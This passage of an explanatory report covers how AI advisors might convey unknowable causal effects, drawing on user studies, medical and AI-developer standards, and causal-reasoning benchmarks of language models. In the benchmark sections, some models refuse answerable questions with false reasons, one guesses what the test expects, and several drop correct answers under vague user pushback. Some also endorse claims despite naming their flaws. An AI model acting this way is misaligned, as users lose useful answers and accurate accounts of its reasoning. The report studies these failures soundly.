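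When people cannot check an answer, a well-placed hedge may help them judge it better without helping them make better choices. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that answers from older language models were correct. With the models' usual explanations, people were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time.

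Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an advisor whose hedges matched its internal confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two agreed. People became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to do better. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Similarly, a patient in the running example could learn that "+20 points" is doubtful and still not know whether to take the treatment.

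### Confidence labels and percentages

Some designers put the uncertainty in a label beside the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. They labelled the answer high or low confidence regardless of whether it was right. A high-confidence label raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, the same increase as when the answer was right.

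People shown percentages (85% or 30%) trusted the chatbot slightly less than people shown the words "high" or "low". The earlier finding in favour of numbers concerned ranges, which describe the quantity itself, whereas these percentages describe confidence in an answer, so the two results are compatible. In interviews with eight users, some took "85%" to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked. A patient could make a similar mistake by assuming that a 95% confidence interval allows for hidden confounding.

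More detailed displays of uncertainty do not necessarily help people judge an AI's advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with an AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors.

The wording also matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's" and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But people seem to have treated an answer nobody could be sure of much like one the speaker merely doubted.

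### Declining to answer

An advisor could also decline to estimate the effect. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

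Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare. When the system refused 2 of the 18 questions, an explanation raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused 4, the increase was too small to rule out chance. Whether the reason was a lack of relevant information or conflicting information made no difference. Refusals also did not make people think the system's other answers were more accurate.

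All 18 questions had known answers, so people had good reason to find refusals unhelpful. They might be more forgiving if the advisor explained that no study could observe the answer. The refusals also offered nothing in place of an answer, whereas an advisor that knew bounds on the answer could report that range.

### Choosing words for bounds

The evidence supports giving a numeric range instead of a vague warning, and the word "estimated" seems too weak to convey uncertainty. The evidence also supports giving specific details rather than general caution. In the puzzle experiment, a precise description of the chosen piece, with no hedge, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points. A comparable detail for a causal estimate might be that people with mild illness may be more likely to seek the treatment. A patient or doctor could compare that with what they know.

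Wording also affects where people think the uncertainty comes from. In the 2023 medical experiment, 21% of people who saw "I'm not sure" blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear". The impersonal group was more likely to mention conflicting evidence or a hard question (52% against 41%). The impersonal wording fits the running example better, because a more capable advisor with the same data would be no more certain. Unlike "I'm not sure", it also didn't make people less willing to use the system. But its effect on accuracy was smaller and could have been due to chance.

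Tone can change people's reactions even when the content stays the same. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 Americans financial advice in different styles, with the same facts and recommendations. Participants were somewhat more willing to rely on advice that read like a financial planner's than on advice that read like an AI's (d = 0.23). Two advisors who report the same bounds could therefore get different responses.

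Participants in these experiments were never told that more data of the same kind would not narrow the range, or that its midpoint was not a best guess. None of the experiments tested an advisor who declined to estimate an effect but still recommended an action. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by telling one group that the treatment raises recovery by 20 points, give or take 6, and another that the effect lies between −8 and +39 points and that more records of the same kind would not narrow this range. They could then ask both groups whether they would take the treatment or wait for a larger study of the same kind. People who understood the second message would see no reason to wait.

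## What an advisor should say and do: published standards and a worked recommendation

Doctors and economists have published standards for advice under uncertainty, and AI developers have begun to write their own. Charles Manski's criticism of false certainty deals most directly with quantities that data cannot determine. The medical and AI standards cover uncertainty more generally, so an advisor has to work out how they apply when nobody can ever check the answer.

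### Incredible certitude and its opposite

In 2011 Manski listed six practices that contribute to incredible certitude, his term for strong conclusions that rest on assumptions with little support. The last column applies his list to the running example and to cases from earlier sections.

| Practice | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction that may be false | Reading the 20-point difference as the treatment's effect because analysts routinely assume that missing outcomes resemble observed ones |
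| Dueling certitudes | Different assumptions produce contradictory predictions | Eighteen lives saved per execution, or eighteen lost |
| Conflating science and advocacy | Someone picks assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance | Limiting the hidden cause to 1.5 because a limit of 2 would cast doubt on the treatment |
| Wishful extrapolation | Someone extends a finding with untenable assumptions | Applying the effect on people swayed by an invitation to everyone else |
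| Illogical certitude | A logical error produces an unfounded conclusion | Deciding that a treatment does nothing because its interval includes zero |
| Media overreach | Reporters publish a finding too early or exaggerate it | Presenting the 12.5% death rate among confirmed Italian cases as the risk for anyone infected |

Manski blames incentives, since scientists reward strong and novel findings and an impatient public rewards simple recommendations. AI developers have a similar incentive, given that people in one experiment were happier with wrong answers than with refusals.

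An advisor can also overstate the uncertainty by disregarding credible information. Dominitz and Manski call a decision maker who does this a "nihilist". An advisor who has good evidence about which patients seek the treatment, but still reports only the range of −42 to +58 points, makes this mistake.

Manski also does not accept simplicity as a way to choose among explanations that fit the data equally well, because he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more often true. In the running example, simplicity would not give an answer. "There is no hidden cause" and "the treatment does nothing" are both simple, but the first implies an effect of +20 points and the second implies an effect of zero.

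### Strong and conditional recommendations in medicine

More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE to write medical guidelines. A guideline panel first rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In the system's original form, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large (usually at least a doubling or halving of risk), if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely hidden causes would have made the treatment look worse than it is.

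The running example would stay at low or below because its risk ratio is only 1.4, the records contain no doses, and the most obvious hidden cause, mild illness among the people who took the treatment, makes the treatment look better.

The panel then makes a strong or a conditional recommendation. A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, and a health authority can usually adopt it as policy. A conditional one means that most would want the treatment but many would not, so a doctor should help each patient decide and an authority should hold a debate before making policy. Except in cases such as life-threatening illness, GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low, but panels often make them anyway. In 2014 Paul Alexander and colleagues found that more than half of the strong recommendations in a set of World Health Organization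 guidelines were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

A conditional recommendation suits the running example because patients with the same facts could reasonably choose differently. But a rating of "low" doesn't explain why the evidence is weak. A flawless trial with very few patients could get the same rating as ten million confounded records, though more patients of the same kind would strengthen only the trial's evidence. GRADE panels record the reasons for their ratings and list bias separately from imprecision. An advisor should give the patient the reason along with the rating.

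### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026, as the company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

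The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how a model should respond when a user may be about to make a mistake. The model should raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but should not privately decide what the user "really" wants. That is close to a rule against choosing a decision criterion for the patient.

In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A patient who asks how to get "the 20-point benefit" is relying on such a premise, and a model should correct it before answering.

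OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. This ranking works only if the answer can be checked. Nobody could place "+20 points" in it, because the true value can never be observed. A later version, outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included guidelines to express uncertainty and, more usefully here, to state assumptions.

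Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It asks the company's model, Claude, to be calibrated, which includes not conveying more or less confidence than it has. Researchers test calibration by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. About 70% of the claims given a 70% probability should turn out true. This test can't be applied to the missing averages a and b, because they have no recorded outcomes. The constitution's section on honesty does not mention this case, but an advisor with no grounds for preferring one value of b to another would break the rule against overstating confidence by naming one.

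Three other passages bear on the running example:

- Anthropic counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as possible forms of deception. "A difference of 20 points, give or take 6" is true of the records, but a patient would probably take it as the effect of the treatment.
- Claude may answer within a framework whose assumptions are clear from context, such as explaining a tarot card without discussing whether tarot works. Analysts may know that "+20 points" assumes no hidden cause. Patients generally don't, so this exception would not cover them.
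- Anthropic regards deliberately vague answers as "epistemic cowardice" when the aim is to avoid controversy or placate someone. Reporting −8 to +39 points is precise about what is unknown, unlike telling the patient that it all depends.

OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*), and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to its constitution.

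### Inductive risk

None of these standards tells an advisor how strong a hidden cause to allow for, or whether to guard against the worst outcome or the largest regret. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that choices like these involve values. His argument has four steps:

1. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
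3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.
4. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas developed the idea in 2000 using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Too many false positives would lead governments to regulate dioxins too strictly, and too many false negatives would lead them to regulate too loosely. Researchers choose a balance between these errors when they set the threshold for a positive result.

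Manski proposes regret as a measure of inductive risk. In a comparison of two treatments, it equals the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by the loss from doing so. Conventional tests typically allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10 to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, whatever the stakes. If either mistake would reduce recovery by 10 points, regret is half a point when the chance of the mistake is 5% and 2 points when it is 20%. Manski sees no reason why a doctor concerned with patients' welfare should accept this imbalance.

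Hidden confounding can make the regret much larger. Suppose the treatment lowers recovery by 10 points, as in the harmful world from the first section. An advisor who treats the raw difference as the treatment's effect will almost certainly recommend it. The regret is then 10 points, and having more records makes the mistake more likely.

Rudner's critics replied that scientists need not accept any hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that they could report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Manski similarly argues that a decision maker can choose sensibly while several hypotheses remain open, even without assigning them probabilities. He would have society decide what counts as welfare and researchers determine which states of the world are possible.

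That division of labour is attractive, but the roles are hard to keep separate. In the running example, researchers would have to choose the limit on the hidden cause, because it cannot be determined from the records. Setting the limit too low lets harmful treatments through, and setting it too high holds back useful ones. Knowledge of the clinic and its patients can narrow the range, but whoever chooses a limit within that range is partly deciding which mistake is worse.

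### Who should make the value judgement

An advisor could choose an assumption and a criterion for the patient, as doctors routinely do. This spares a sick or hurried patient from having to learn decision theory, but the patient may not notice that the advisor made a choice. As Anthropic noted in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), a model's answers to questions with no universal right answer inevitably reflect values.

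Asking the patient respects their values, but hardly anyone knows whether they prefer maximin to minimax regret. An advisor could instead ask whether they would mind more missing a cure or taking something that made them worse. Patients can't be expected to choose a limit on the odds of treatment, because that is mostly a factual matter, but they can supply relevant facts, such as how ill they felt when they decided to seek help.

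The advisor could instead show how the answer changes with the assumptions and the decision criterion. Manski and two colleagues took this approach to climate policy in 2021. Climate scientists usually combine dozens of models into one forecast, partly because they think policymakers need a single projection. Manski's group treated every credible model as possibly true and looked for the policy that minimised the largest possible regret. A full table of assumptions and criteria would be too much for a patient, and most of it would often be unnecessary. For limits up to 5/3 in the running example, every criterion considered so far favours treatment, so asking about values would waste the patient's time.

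The advisor should probably work out where the recommendation changes and ask about the patient's values only if it changes within the plausible range. If the patient would rather not answer, the advisor can apply a default and say what it is.

### Is the quantity really hidden, and does it matter?

An advisor should look for better data before it reports bounds or tells anyone that the answer is unknowable. Severity may be missing from the clinic's database but recorded in doctors' handwritten notes, or another hospital may have run a trial. An AI system can search for such sources much faster than a doctor can.

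The best choice may also be the same whatever the unknown quantity is. If the hidden cause is limited to a factor of 2, the average effect lies between −8 and +39 points. A patient who would accept the side effects only for a gain of 40 points should then decline, and one who values the treatment's pain relief as much as 10 points of recovery should accept, since the relief outweighs even an 8-point loss.

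Some decisions depend on only part of what is unknown. Suppose a health authority currently lets people choose and is considering treating everyone. Nothing would change for those who already take the treatment, so the authority doesn't need to know the missing average a. The change in overall recovery would be 0.6 × (b − 0.50), or between −6 and +21 percentage points under the same limit.

### A draft for a health authority

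Suppose instead that the present arrangement is ending, and the authority must either make the treatment standard care, withdraw it, or split patients between the two. Cost and side effects do not matter, and everyone offered the treatment takes it. An advisor could write:

> Of the people who took this treatment, 70% recovered, compared with 50% of those who did not. We cannot tell from these records how much of the difference the treatment caused, and more records of the same kind would not help. Without further assumptions, treating everyone could raise the recovery rate by up to 58 percentage points or lower it by up to 42, compared with treating no one. If the two groups were alike in every way that affects recovery, the effect would be +20 points. We doubt that they were, so we assume that unrecorded differences raise or lower a person's odds of taking the treatment by at most a factor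 of 2, which puts the effect between −8 and +39 points. This limit is our judgement, and it would be wrong if people with mild illness were much keener to take the treatment. If the true factor is below about 1.67, the treatment helps on average. Treating everyone gives the best worst case, and also the highest expected recovery rate if you consider all the remaining possibilities equally likely. Treating a random 83% minimizes the largest possible loss from a wrong decision. Withdrawing the treatment makes sense if you will accept only one that cannot lower the recovery rate. We recommend treating 83% of patients by open lottery for one year, then giving everyone whichever option did better. Records of how ill patients were at the start could change this advice, as could evidence for a looser limit. With a factor of 3, we would treat 68%.

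The lottery limits the largest loss to 6.6 points, compared with 8 for treating everyone. This gain is small, and the stronger reason for the lottery is that it is also a trial. With 10,000 patients, it would estimate the average effect to within about 3 points.

### A draft for one patient

A single patient cannot be 83% treated. The advisor should also ask what the patient would do without advice, because that determines which missing average matters. If the patient would otherwise go untreated, the missing average is b, which, under the same limit of 2, is between 40% and 85%.

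> About 50 in 100 people like you recover without this treatment. Nobody can observe how many of the same 100 would have recovered with it. I think the number is between 40 and 85, but the middle of that range is not a best guess, and a larger study of the same kind would not narrow it. If people who take the treatment were just like people who don't, the number would be 70 and I would recommend the treatment. But they may be less ill to begin with, and if they are much less ill, the number could even be below 40. Within my range, taking the treatment could lower your chance of recovery by up to 10 points, and going without it could mean missing a gain of up to 35. I would recommend taking it if you want to limit how much you could lose by choosing wrongly, or if you think every number in my range is equally likely. I would recommend going without it if you would rather keep the 50% chance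 you can count on. You told me you would mind missing a cure more than a small loss, so I suggest taking it. I would reconsider if your clinic could tell us how people as ill as you did with and without it, or if the side effects would be hard for you to bear.

A patient who would otherwise take the treatment needs different advice. Such patients recover 70% of the time with it and somewhere between 25% and 75% of the time without it.

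| Criterion | Health authority | Patient who would otherwise go without | Patient who would otherwise take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the effect | −8 to +39 points | −10 to +35 | −5 to +45 |
| Highest expected recovery, all remaining values of a and b equally likely | Treat everyone | Take it | Take it |
| Best worst case (maximin) | Treat everyone | Go without | Take it |
| No possible loss (maximin improvement) | Treat no one | Go without | Go without |
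| Smallest largest regret | Treat 83% | Take it | Take it |

Under maximin, the authority should choose treatment but the first patient should not, although both have the same data and face the same limit. The patient compares a worst-case recovery rate of 40% with treatment to a known rate of 50% without it. The authority must also consider the people who would otherwise have taken the treatment, whose recovery rate could fall to 25% without it. If an AI advisor gave every patient the authority's answer, that answer would be wrong for some of them by their own criterion.

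### Hedging by action

Besides stating a range, which affects what a person believes, an advisor can recommend an action that limits the harm from a mistake. This works even if the person misreads the range.

The simplest approach is to prefer a step the patient can undo. A short course of tablets leaves more options open than an operation. The patient can stop taking them if side effects appear, although getting better would not show that the tablets worked. Waiting is not always reversible, since an untreated illness may get worse.

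A small trial also reduces the uncertainty. With 100 patients in each group, it would estimate the average effect to within about 14 percentage points either way, which is imprecise but better than more records like the existing ones could provide. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 patients in each group. GRADE allows this approach, since a panel can recommend that doctors use a treatment only in research.

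If no trial is possible, the advisor can suggest measuring something related. For example, doctors could grade the severity of a few hundred past cases from the medical notes, then compare equally ill patients who did and did not get the treatment.

Relying on a proxy for the outcome is riskier. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent sudden death. In a trial published in 1989, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

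### One model advising millions of people

A doctor's mistaken assumption affects that doctor's patients, but if a million people in the running example follow the same AI model's advice, the model's developer has in effect set a treatment policy. Anthropic recognises the general problem in its constitution, where it notes that Claude talks with many people at once and warns against "a homogenization of views".

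One remedy, based on the theory of fractional recommendations, could be for the model to recommend the treatment to a random 83% of the people who ask. The theory is about a planner, and applying it to a chatbot is an inference, not a proposal by Manski or either company. If the hidden cause is limited to a factor of 2, advising everyone to take the treatment could lose up to 80,000 recoveries per million people, and the split would reduce that maximum to about 66,000. If the developer also recorded outcomes, the random advice would work like the clinic's randomised invitation and narrow the bounds for later patients.

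The objections are serious. The model would tell 170,000 people to go without a treatment it might expect to help them, in order to reduce the largest possible loss by 14,000 recoveries. It would deceive them if it presented the result of a coin toss as its considered judgement, and it would be experimenting on them without consent if it collected their outcomes without asking. It would also treat identical people differently. An open invitation to join a randomised trial would produce the same knowledge and avoid most of these problems.

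Consulting several models does not replace evidence about the missing outcomes. Manski notes that an averaged forecast can look more accurate purely because of algebra. If one model predicts an effect of 0 and another predicts 20, and the truth is 0, their squared errors average 200. The averaged prediction of 10 has a squared error of only 100, although averaging added no information. Models that rely on the same records and assume that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones also tend to make the same mistake.

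Variety can arise more honestly if the model explains the point at which its advice would change and lets people apply their own values. Some will then take the treatment and others won't. The split may be far from 83%, and the records will be confounded again because people chose for themselves. But nobody will have received advice that the model's evidence suggested was wrong for them.

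## Tests of language models on questions the data cannot answer

Both drafts in the last section state early on that the records cannot settle how well the treatment works. An AI advisor can write such a sentence only if it recognises the situation, and many tests of AI systems on causal questions do not check for this. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) compares its own benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with eight others. One of these, CLadder (2023), contains only questions that have an answer. Another, CausalProfiler, simulates hidden confounding but scores only how close an estimate comes to the truth, so a guess that happens to be correct gets full marks.

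Published studies contain few unanswerable questions because researchers prefer problems they can solve. In the collections of real studies that Leban and colleagues drew on, 99.6% of cases were identifiable (called "point-identified" earlier in this report). They therefore built artificial worlds in which they could control what could be learned from the data.

### Artificial worlds with hidden causes

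They make each world in four steps:

1. A program draws a causal graph, sometimes with a hidden common cause, and picks equations that determine each variable from its causes.
2. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a short story that mentions every cause and effect. Further checks by language models compare the story with the graph.
3. The program generates a table of data from the equations and leaves out the hidden causes. In harder versions, it also replaces some of the other variables with noisy measurements and supplies their true values for only a small share of the rows.
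4. Software works out from the graph whether unlimited data would determine the quantity in question. If not, the only correct answer is to abstain.

An agent, here a language model that can write and run code, then receives the story, a question and, for most tasks, the data, but never the equations.

In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how easily water passes through the soil, which nobody has measured. Irrigation increases erosion, and the soil affects erosion too. The subsidy is an instrument, like the randomised invitation in the running example. It reveals something about farmers whom a subsidy would sway, but it does not determine the average effect of irrigation across all farms. The agent has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating that average effect. The right answer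 is the code that the question provides for an effect that is not identifiable.

Twelve agents took each of two exams three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in a mix based largely on real studies, and 16 of them have no identifiable answer. The hard exam has 200 tasks with noisier data and more complicated graphs, and 56 have no identifiable answer.

Every agent understood the stories easily, and when asked only to reconstruct the graph, the agents did so perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. But the stories name the hidden cause, which a real patient's records would not do. The exams therefore test whether an agent understands the consequences of a hidden cause, which is easier than suspecting an unmentioned one.

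### Recognising an unanswerable question

The table pools the detailed results by type of task. Percentages are averages over three runs, and the last column gives the lowest and highest number of answerable tasks that the agent refused in a single run.

| Agent | Abstained on the realistic exam's 16 unanswerable tasks | Abstained on the hard exam's 56 unanswerable tasks | Refused, of the hard exam's 144 answerable tasks |
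|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 100% | 0 to 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 88% | 10 to 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 50% | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% | 6 to 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56% | 80% | 4 to 5 |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 54% | 76% | 10 to 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 85% | 0 to 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50% | 90% | 4 to 6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 46% | 76% | 6 to 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 44% | 58% | 11 to 15 |
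| Kimi K3 | 35% | 51% | 1 to 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31% | 44% | 10 to 17 |

GPT-6 Astra abstained almost exactly when it should have. GPT-5.5 also abstained on most of the unanswerable tasks, but on the hard exam it abstained on more than ten answerable ones in a typical run. On the realistic exam, the other ten agents abstained on only 31 to 60% of the unanswerable tasks. Their errors had little to do with general weakness, since seven of the ten got at least 96% of the exam's answerable right-or-wrong questions right.

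Most agents did better on the hard exam than on the realistic one, partly because the hard exam's unanswerable tasks include easier kinds. In 13 of these tasks, a hidden cause leaves two measurable traces but there is no instrument, and ten of the twelve agents abstained on them more than 92% of the time. The realistic exam's percentages are also rough because they are based on 16 tasks, so each task counts for about 6 percentage points.

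Newer models were not always better at abstaining. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.5, but Kimi K3 did worse than Kimi K2.6 on both exams. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on the hard exam and slightly worse on the realistic one.

Agents were also inconsistent across runs. The realistic exam has five unanswerable tasks with direct questions about identification. Qwen ran each task three times and abstained at least once on all five, but it abstained every time on only one. A patient who asked such a model the same question twice could be told different things about whether the data can answer it.

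On the hard exam, the median attempt that ended in an unjustified answer used about 116,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), compared with 26,000 for a correct abstention. Agents that did not notice the problem often ran a full statistical analysis of a quantity that the data could not determine. A long and careful calculation by an advisor is therefore not evidence that the question could be answered from the data.

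### Why instruments mislead agents

Across all runs, agents made 796 false claims that an effect was identifiable. In 502 of these, the story was built around an instrument, and in another 243, a larger graph contained something resembling one.

On the irrigation question, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained in all three runs. Seven agents gave the same wrong answer in all three, namely that no adjustment would work but that the effect was identifiable in some other way. Leban and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found several routes to the answer:

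- Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote that the subsidy was a valid instrument. It then recalled that an instrument of this kind yields only Balke and Pearl's bounds, and changed its answer.
- Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument might identify only a local effect. It then guessed that the question came from "a course or dataset where they expect" the other answer, and gave that one.
- Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear and additive, which would have made the instrument sufficient. Nothing in the story supported this, and the task came with no data for checking it.
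- Qwen checked the three conditions for a valid instrument, found that they held, and stopped there. It never asked whose effect the instrument would identify.

Opus's mistake is the most instructive for advice, because many analysts would also have assumed that irrigation had the same effect on every farm. Under that assumption, the effect on farmers swayed by the subsidy would be the effect on all farmers. An analyst could legitimately report an estimate that depends on the assumption, provided the reader knew about it. Opus instead treated the assumption as if the story had stated it.

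Opus did something similar on a question from the hard exam. It wrote that the instrument alone did not identify the average effect, then calculated an estimate anyway. The instrument explained only 0.6% of the variation in the treatment, and Opus justified the estimate by assuming that the effect was the same everywhere. GPT-6 Astra wrote much the same about the instrument but abstained.

### Refusing questions that have answers

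An effect can sometimes be identified despite a hidden common cause. Suppose a tablet works only by raising the level of a drug in the blood. Unmeasured severity of illness affects who takes the tablet and who recovers, but does not otherwise affect the blood level. An analyst can then measure how the tablet changes the blood level and how the blood level affects recovery among people who made the same choice about the tablet, and combine the two. Statisticians call this the front-door method.

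Agents often declared an effect unidentifiable because they saw an unmeasured cause of both treatment and outcome, even though the data determined the answer. On one such task, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA abstained in every run. An advisor with this habit would withhold a useful estimate and give a convincing but false reason for doing so.

A smaller test suggests that some agents call an effect unidentifiable when the data are only noisy. Leban and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 and Qwen ten answerable tasks, each with clean, noisy and very noisy data. On two front-door tasks, Kimi gave an estimate with the clean and noisy data but abstained with the very noisy data. Its stated reason was that the causal graph made the effect unidentifiable, but the graph was the same in all three versions. Better measurements would have helped with these tasks, but a user who believed Kimi's explanation would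 have seen no reason to collect them.

The wording of the story also changed some answers. Another test gave the same two models ten problems, each with four stories attached to identical numbers. Most answers stayed the same, but on a front-door problem, both models abstained for the same two stories and tried to answer for the other two. On an unanswerable problem, Qwen abstained for three stories but claimed the quantity was identifiable for the fourth, in which rain gauges and satellites measured a hidden level of rainfall. It seems to have matched the story to a known statistical method for such paired measurements without checking the method's extra assumptions. These tests are too small to show how common such errors are.

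### Intervals that are too narrow

When an effect was identifiable, the exams often required a 95% interval, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Only 39% of the twelve agents' 2,231 intervals did. The share fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the noisiest data.

In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval around it was too narrow. These intervals would typically have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. By that measure, an agent that reported a margin of error of 6 points in the running example should have reported about 16.

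GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on the unanswerable tasks but came fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, partly because its intervals contained the truth 46% of the time. An agent can thus correctly decline to give a number when a question is unanswerable and still be overconfident in its other estimates.

These intervals account only for sampling and measurement error. An advisor that reports bounds has to widen each end to allow for the same errors, so an agent with this weakness would report bounds that are too narrow even if it derived the formula correctly.

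### What makes a refusal wise

Abstaining is a single code on these exams, but a patient would need more than that. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a "wise refusal", which a reply such as "more research is needed" does not meet. The model must name the specific threat to the conclusion, ask for the missing information that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the causal claim until it has that information.

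The benchmark has 5,147 short written cases from medicine, finance, sport and seven other fields. A core team of 40 people, mostly graduate students, developed it with the help of language models. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model giving a wise refusal would point this out and ask whether anyone had compared equally skilled players. In the running example, the model would say that takers may have been less ill to begin with, and ask how ill they were.

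No missing record could settle some counterfactual cases. One is whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The right label is "conditional", because the answer depends on coaching, injuries and team-mates in seasons that never happened.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes a forerunner, CausalT3, with 454 cases. The table combines results from a set of 100 cases, half of them valid claims, and another set of 304. Chang collected the answers between 2025 and January 2026, so the models are old. The most recent is GPT-5.2.

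| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Right at first | Right after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 60% | 100% | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% | 81.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 61.8% | 87.2% |

Chang identifies the Claude Sonnet model as version 3.5 and Geng and colleagues as version 4.5, with identical figures, so its version is uncertain.

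The first two columns show why a test of caution also needs claims that the model should accept. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected nearly every bad claim, but also 60% of the good ones, including conclusions from sound designs such as randomised trials. A patient asking about a well-tested drug could therefore have received the same warning as one asking about a rumour.

The last two columns show what happened when a user told the model that it was probably wrong and should think again, regardless of whether its answer was correct. Claude Sonnet changed three-quarters of its correct answers. GPT-3.5 became more accurate because it corrected all its wrong answers and changed only about a fifth of its right ones. Vague doubt did more damage than direct arguments for the flawed conclusion, which most models did not adopt.

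This weakness matters more when nobody can check the answer. A patient who wants to hear "+20 points" can say "I think you're wrong" to an advisor that has declined to give a single figure. If the advisor then gives one, no later result for that patient will reveal the mistake.

### Naming a flaw and ignoring it

Geng and colleagues also tested whether five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) acted on the flaws they identified. On 1,000 cases, the models identified the flaw 77 to 91% of the time. But in 48 to 55% of all cases, they identified it and still gave a final answer that did not reflect it, for example by warning of confounding and then endorsing the causal claim.

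Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% rate of ignoring flaws that it had named may not carry over to other questions. On a different set of 1,360 cases, chosen because a correlation made a false causal claim tempting, the model accepted the false claim only 1.5% of the time. The choice of cases, or how strictly graders judged the final answer, must account for much of the difference. Even so, a model that mentions confounding in its answer may not have allowed for it.

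Models can also hedge too much. On 100 counterfactual questions, Chang found that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time and rejected only 20% of invalid claims, while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. Yet in a breakdown of errors, Chang classified only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers as excessive hedging, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Chang proposes a check that does not require knowing the correct answer. The model has to name the variables, sketch the causes and state its assumptions, and a judge rejects the final answer if it contradicts that reasoning or repeats what the user wanted to hear. The model then tries again, up to a limit. Chang reports that this made GPT-5.2 hedge less and judge claims better, but did not test which part of the procedure was responsible. The check can catch a model that identifies confounding and then recommends the treatment as if there were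 none, but not one that consistently relies on a false assumption.

### Grading bounds and decisions

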